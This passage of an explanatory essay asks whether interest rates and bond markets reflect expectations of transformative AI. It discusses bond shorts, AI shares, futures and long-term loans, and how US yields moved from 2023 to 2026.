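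Todd concluded that most people who accept the thesis should own fewer bonds. He took a neutral portfolio to be about 50% shares, 20% real assets such as property, and 30% bonds. He guessed that someone who expects long bonds to return 1.5% a year instead of 3.5% would cut the bond share to between zero and 10%, without shorting them. Moving 30% of a portfolio from bonds with a duration of 20 into cash avoids a loss of about 12% of the portfolio if yields rise two percentage points. It involves no borrow fee and no margin call (a broker's demand for more cash when a position loses money).

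Halperin disputed the floor at zero, saying that portfolio theory allows negative holdings and that the best mix might now include a short. Todd agreed that a large short could make sense if timelines were much shorter or the market was about to reprice.

### AI shares

Several commenters asked why anyone would trade bonds when they could buy shares in Microsoft, the chipmakers TSMC and Samsung, or ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. In their companion post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish call it futile to forecast AI timelines from share prices. In the comments, they accepted that shares could still be a good way to make money for someone willing to make more assumptions, such as that computing power will be scarce and that listed companies will keep the profits.

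Halperin showed how much depends on the extra assumptions. A standard formula sets the price of the whole share market at P = D/(r − g), where D is the dividend and g its growth rate. If dividends grow with the economy and r follows the Ramsey rule, this becomes

P = D/(ρ + (σ − 1)g)

If σ is 1, growth cancels out of the share-price formula, so an AI boom doesn't change share prices. If σ is 2 and ρ is 0.01, a jump in growth from 2% to 30% cuts share prices by 90%. Economists disagree about whether σ is above or below 1.

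The formula covers the market as a whole, and a company whose profits outgrow the economy can do far better. Cameron Holmes, another forum member, expected higher returns from less capital by buying the companies that AI would help, including chip and data-centre suppliers, and shorting those it would disrupt. A rise in interest rates hurts both groups, so much of its effect on the combined position cancels out. Choosing the companies is still hard. OpenAI was then valued at $30 billion, and one commenter calculated that a third of it would be worth only 0.6% of Microsoft. Even a hundredfold return, the most OpenAI allowed its investors, would have raised Microsoft's value by only 60%.

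AI shares and bond shorts are also both exposed to a pause in AI development, so holding both does not diversify against that risk. *Financial Costs of an AI Pause?* (2026), on the Bayesian Investor Blog, estimates that a pause would lower the prices of different groups of AI shares by 34% to 69% and make interest rates rise much more slowly.

### A narrower bet with futures

One commenter used Eurodollar futures instead of bonds. These settled at 100 minus the three-month dollar interest rate on a given date. He shorted contracts for the distant future and bought contracts for 2025. If rates rise equally at both dates, the gain on one side cancels the loss on the other. The pair makes money only if short-term rates rise between the two dates, so it is less exposed to inflation and central bank policy over the next year or two.

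He spent nearly two months offering to sell the December 2032 contract at lower and lower prices, but found no buyers. He settled for the September 2029 contract, where he could trade a decent amount within days. That gave him a bet on nominal rates between 2025 and 2029, which is useless to someone who expects investors to notice AI in 2031.

### Who will lend for thirty years?

Borrowing avoids all of these timing problems, but it requires a willing lender. Chow and colleagues compare a borrower's expectations with the yield on government bonds, but individuals cannot borrow at that rate. By the break-even rule from their extinction example, a loan that costs 4% a year after inflation is worth taking only if the yearly extinction risk is above 3.8%. At 10%, which is closer to the rate on unsecured credit, the break-even risk is about 9%.

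Unsecured loans on suitable terms barely exist. One commenter argued that nobody will lend money for consumption or donations if most of it isn't due for fifteen years or more, because most people who wanted such a loan would default. A lender who came to share the borrower's forecast would also refuse. Shorting a bond fund doesn't give a small investor cash to spend either, because brokers normally keep the proceeds as collateral and require more on top.

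A thirty-year mortgage requires the borrower to own or buy a house and to start repaying at once. At 6.5%, a $300,000 mortgage costs about $1,900 a month. If the world ended after ten years, the borrower would have paid about $228,000, whereas a loan due in one sum at the end of its term would have required no payments.

Student loans come closer. The UK government caps the interest on its student loans and writes off any balance left after a set number of years, according to the education charity Sutton Trust. But borrowers must enrol on a course, and most can get only part of the maximum living-cost loan. The commenter who raised student loans thought the personal upside was pretty limited.

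Debt is also dangerous if AI arrives and brings neither extinction nor shared wealth. Simon_M quoted a friend's warning that if AI makes human labour worthless, people will have only the capital they already own and will not want to owe anyone money. When asked whether donors should borrow to fund AI safety, Yudkowsky said they should not do so until timelines were blatantly shorter, long-term loans were available and there was something useful to spend the money on.

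People can spend their savings faster without a lender. In *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, Jakob expects shrewd believers in short timelines to do that instead of betting. Joel Becker similarly argued that people have no reason to take out an expensive loan while they still have assets to spend.

This calls for a moderate change. If we leave out interest, someone with log utility who lives off savings would do best to spend half this decade and half the next, provided money is certain to keep its value in both. If there is a 50% chance that money will be worthless in the second decade, the best split is two-thirds now and one-third later, with the later third covering expenses if AI has not arrived.

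## What have interest rates done since January 2023, and was AI the reason?

Long-term US interest rates have risen since Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published their post, and most versions of the short would probably have made money. The 30-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to about 3% in August 2026, close to an 18-year high according to *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026).

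| Date | Real yield | Nominal yield |
|---|---|---|
| Turn of 2022–23 | 1.6% (30-year) | 3.5% (30-year) |
| September 2025 | about 2.6% (30-year) | – |
| Early December 2025 | 1.85% (10-year) | 4.11% (10-year) |
| 31 March 2026 | 2.75% (30-year) | – |
| 23 July 2026 | – | above 5% (30-year) |
| 14 August 2026 | about 3% (30-year) | – |
| 15 October 2026 | – | 5.43% (30-year), 5.10% (10-year) |
| Early December 2026 | 2.91% (10-year) | 5.07% (10-year) |

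Roughly one percentage point of the 1.4-point rise in the 30-year real yield came before 2026. Halperin gave the one-point figure in September 2025, in the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*. At the end of March 2026, he put the real yield at 2.75% in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). By 23 July, the 30-year nominal yield had been above 5% for 13 trading days in a row, the longest such run since 2007 according to Ma (2026), *US 30-year Treasury streak*. It was still 5.43% on 15 October, after a sharp one-day fall that Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, attributed to doubts about AI.

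Higher expected inflation does not explain the past year's rise in 10-year yields. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026), the nominal yield rose 0.96 percentage points in the year to early December, while the real yield rose 1.06. The gap between them, a market measure of expected inflation, narrowed slightly.

### A small rise by the model's standards

Even if AI caused the entire 1.4-point rise, that is less than half the three-point rise that the post's model derives from Cotra's timelines. By the model's rule of thumb, a 1.4-point rise corresponds to a yearly chance of transformative AI of about 1.4%, or roughly a one-in-four chance over twenty years. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance within ten years should expect a rise of 6.5 points.

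The economist Stephen Kirchner made a similar point in August 2026. In *What's not to like about rising bond yields?*, he suggested that Halperin would perhaps say yields had not risen enough to be consistent with AI transforming growth.

### Who made money?

The change in yields gives a rough estimate of what shorting LTPZ, the fund of inflation-linked bonds, earned. A single-payment bond with about the same duration as the fund loses 24% when its yield rises from 1.6% to 3%. If interest on the sale proceeds covered the real yield and inflation adjustment that the short seller owed, the position gained about 24% before borrowing fees between January 2023 and mid-August 2026. A 7% annual borrowing fee, charged on a position that shrank as the price fell, would have cost about 22% over that period. The short seller would have earned almost nothing after the fee, despite being right about real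 yields for more than three years.

Shorting ordinary Treasuries worked better. The 30-year nominal yield rose by 1.9 percentage points between January 2023 and 15 October 2026, close to the two-point rise in Todd's example. A bond with a duration of 18 would have lost about 28% of its price. The next table gives estimates of what the inverse funds made from that move, before interest and fees, assuming bond prices had a yearly volatility of 15%.

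| Fund | Estimate by the post's method | Estimate with convexity and daily resetting |
|---|---|---|
| TBF (minus one times) | 35% | 28% |
| TBT (minus two times) | 69% | 51% |
| TTT (minus three times) | 104% | 63% |

The TTT estimate depends heavily on volatility. At 20% volatility instead of 15%, TTT gains only 10% while the unleveraged TBF gains 20%, so an investor who correctly forecast the rise in yields could have earned half as much by taking three times the exposure.

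A holder of TLT, a fund of ordinary long-dated Treasuries, would have lost an estimated 15% or so, even after counting interest of 3.5% a year. Todd's milder advice, to own fewer bonds, would therefore have helped. An investor who moved 30% of a portfolio from such bonds into cash avoided a price loss equal to about 8% of the whole portfolio. People who took out long fixed-rate loans in early 2023 probably did well too, since a similar loan would cost more today.

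AI shares did far better than any of these. Halperin told the Future of Life Institute that Nvidia had risen by about 1,000% since the post and that Microsoft had doubled or tripled. He also pointed to Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose debates with him had inspired the post and who now runs Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bets on rapid AI progress. According to press reports Halperin cited, the fund had about $1.5 billion and a return of 47%. Aschenbrenner has said that he also expects interest rates to rise once bond traders recognize the prospect of rapid AI progress.

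The forum members who asked why anyone would bother with bonds were right about returns over this period. Their bet paid off because AI companies did well, and it did not require anyone to expect explosive growth or extinction.

### Borrowers or savers?

AI can raise interest rates even if nobody saves less, because companies may want to borrow more to build data centres. A short seller profits either way, but only a fall in saving would show that investors expect transformative AI. A company borrowing for a data centre needs to believe that customers will pay to use it, and its lenders only need to believe that they will be repaid.

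Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, Robertson reported. An investment strategist at BlackRock, the asset manager, described an unusual competition for capital. According to a May 2026 Reuters column, long-term bond markets might at last be adjusting to AI companies' spending plans. Halperin agreed in the Mercatus Center interview that AI companies' demand for capital was "probably" raising rates already, and mentioned a Meta bond of about $27 billion.

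There is much less evidence that people are saving less. Halperin told the Future of Life Institute that ten-year growth forecasts from investment banks and consultancies had hardly changed on average by September 2025. He had heard that some people in San Francisco who take AI seriously had cut back on saving, and he cited his colleague Anton Korinek, an economist who was putting less into his children's college fund. Others wanted to save more because the future looked so uncertain.

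Governments are borrowing too, on a larger scale. The US deficit for 2026 was heading for $1.9 trillion, or 6% of GDP, compared with $220 billion of corporate bonds. Economists at CCB International, a Hong Kong investment bank, told Ma that long yields increasingly reflected worries about the sustainability of US public finances. Haver Analytics' *Putting Current Bond Yields into Historical Perspective* (2026) doubts that explanation, though its author considers the deficits a major problem.

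Short-term yields rose more than long-term yields over the past year, which suggests that deficits were not the main cause of the rise. According to EconoTimes, the two-year yield rose by 1.34 percentage points in the year to early December and the ten-year yield by 0.96. If investors had mainly feared government debt in the distant future, long-term yields should have risen more. Two-year yields depend mostly on what investors expect the Federal Reserve to do, and by December traders saw no chance that it would leave rates unchanged at its next meeting.

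AI may be partly responsible for the expected rate rises, because building data centres adds to growth, and faster growth gives a central bank more reason to raise rates. Yardeni calls the AI build-out a major engine of US growth. AI spending may therefore have affected yields more than it would have through bond sales alone, even if no investor expected 30% growth.

### Two bad weeks for AI

If AI spending was holding yields up, yields should fall when investors begin to doubt that spending. Two episodes in autumn 2026 gave conflicting evidence on this.

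On 15 October, the 10-year yield fell 0.09 percentage points and the 30-year yield fell 0.10, even though two reports showed higher inflation than expected, which normally raises yields. That week, the bonds of CoreWeave, which runs AI data centres, had dropped below 80 cents on the dollar. The research firm Gartner had estimated that data-centre operators would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their costs and earn healthy returns, but projected only $3.6 trillion. Yardeni concluded that investors had lowered their growth forecasts because the boom might slow, and that optimism about growth had largely caused the earlier surge in yields.

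Three weeks later, AI shares sold off again after the US midterm elections, as investors worried about tighter rules for data centres. The two-year and ten-year yields fell that week, but the ten-year interest rate that bond prices imply for a loan starting in ten years did not. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, took this as evidence that government debt, not AI, had pushed up long yields. He added that company borrowing was still far below its level during the technology boom of the early 2000s.

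The October figures show the opposite on Brooks's kind of measure. Yields fell by 0.09 percentage points at ten years and 0.10 at thirty, which implies that the rate for the twenty years in between also fell by about 0.1 points. The November test is also confounded, because an election that changes control of Congress is news about future deficits as well as AI regulation. A strong employment report also raised the two-year yield that week.

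Neither episode gives much support to the mechanism in the post. If investors had put a substantial probability on transformative AI within ten years, distant interest rates would have been especially high, and a threat to the build-out should have brought them down sharply. Distant rates fell slightly in October and did not fall in November.

### Good AI news, lower yields

Economists have also tested many AI announcements together, which makes it less likely that one unrelated event drives the result. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) compared Treasury yields 15 trading days before and after major model releases by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek on 15 dates in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average. At a duration of 20, a short seller would have lost about 2.4% per release.

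To see whether chance could explain this, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates and measured the change in yields around each set. The probability of a change as extreme as the real one was about 3% for 10-year bonds and 2% for 20-year bonds. Yields on inflation-linked and corporate bonds also fell. The authors had expected unusually large moves in both directions, since some releases must have impressed investors and others disappointed them, but the moves were of ordinary size and tended to be downward.

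In their simple model, the average release either lowered expected annual growth by about 0.13 percentage points, if σ is 1, or cut the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by the same amount. Under the second reading, 15 releases would cut that chance by about two percentage points in total, so investors would have had to begin 2023 believing it was at least 2%. Cotra's forecast implied a chance that high, but Chow and colleagues thought bond prices allowed only a far lower one.

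The 2026 version of the paper covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. Andrews and Farboodi counted a release as good news if a Metaculus forecast of when general AI will arrive moved closer around that date, and as bad news if it moved further away. Yields fell clearly around the 17 good-news releases, but the 13 bad-news releases had no clear effect. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, a fall that strong had a 0.7% probability of arising by chance over the shorter window and 4% over a window of 30 trading days on each side.

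This is the opposite of what a short seller needs. One possible reason is that bondholders fear losing out. Another is that faster AI progress would raise tax revenue and make US government debt safer. But the price of insurance against a US default barely moved around the releases, which is some evidence against the second explanation. In a related study that Andrews and Farboodi cite, the economist Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of models whose weights are kept private and rose around releases of models that anyone can download. That would fit the idea that the effect on yields depends on who gets the gains.

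Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, used three-day windows, which are less likely to pick up unrelated news than windows of several weeks. They studied the natural rate, which is the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed, and estimated it from bond prices after removing the extra return that investors demand for risk. Averaged over four models, the rate rose by 1.16 percentage points from its low in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025. It fell by a total of 0.28 points around 26 AI releases and 0.23 points around Federal Reserve meetings. It rose by 0.23 points, about a fifth of the overall increase, around 52 pieces of news about taxes, spending and deficits. Most of the increase came on days with no such event, which they call a puzzle.

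Their data stop before the 2026 surge in yields. Model releases are also a poor guide to AI companies' borrowing, since investors learn about spending plans from earnings calls and bond sales. AI news could therefore lower the long-run rate investors expect while AI construction raises what borrowers pay today. The results also don't rule out Brooks's explanation, because it concerns the extra return for risk, which the two economists remove. The 10-year nominal yield, which includes that extra return, rose by a total of 0.65 percentage points around the fiscal events, although a rise of that size could easily be due to chance.

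### Halperin's view of the rise

Halperin has not claimed that the higher yields vindicate him. In September 2025 he told the Future of Life Institute that the rise of two to three percentage points since the pandemic was "probably not because of AI" and that central banks fighting inflation were the likelier cause. He gave the Mercatus Center much the same explanation in March 2026. He said the 30-year real yield was the highest in 20 or 25 years, but still within historical norms and far below what investors would demand if they shared the expectations about AI common in San Francisco. He also thought 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates.

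Halperin also distinguished between short and long timelines. Markets correct mistakes more easily when a bet pays off soon, because traders do not have to tie up money for decades. Low rates therefore made him substantially more confident that scenarios such as *AI 2027*, which describes superhuman AI within a few years, are unlikely. He considered them weaker evidence about AI in twenty or thirty years. He said he was much more optimistic about transformative AI than markets were, and he had moved at least half of his working time from monetary policy to the economics of AI. He still thought it highly probable that interest rates would rise considerably before such AI arrived, and said they might already have started to.
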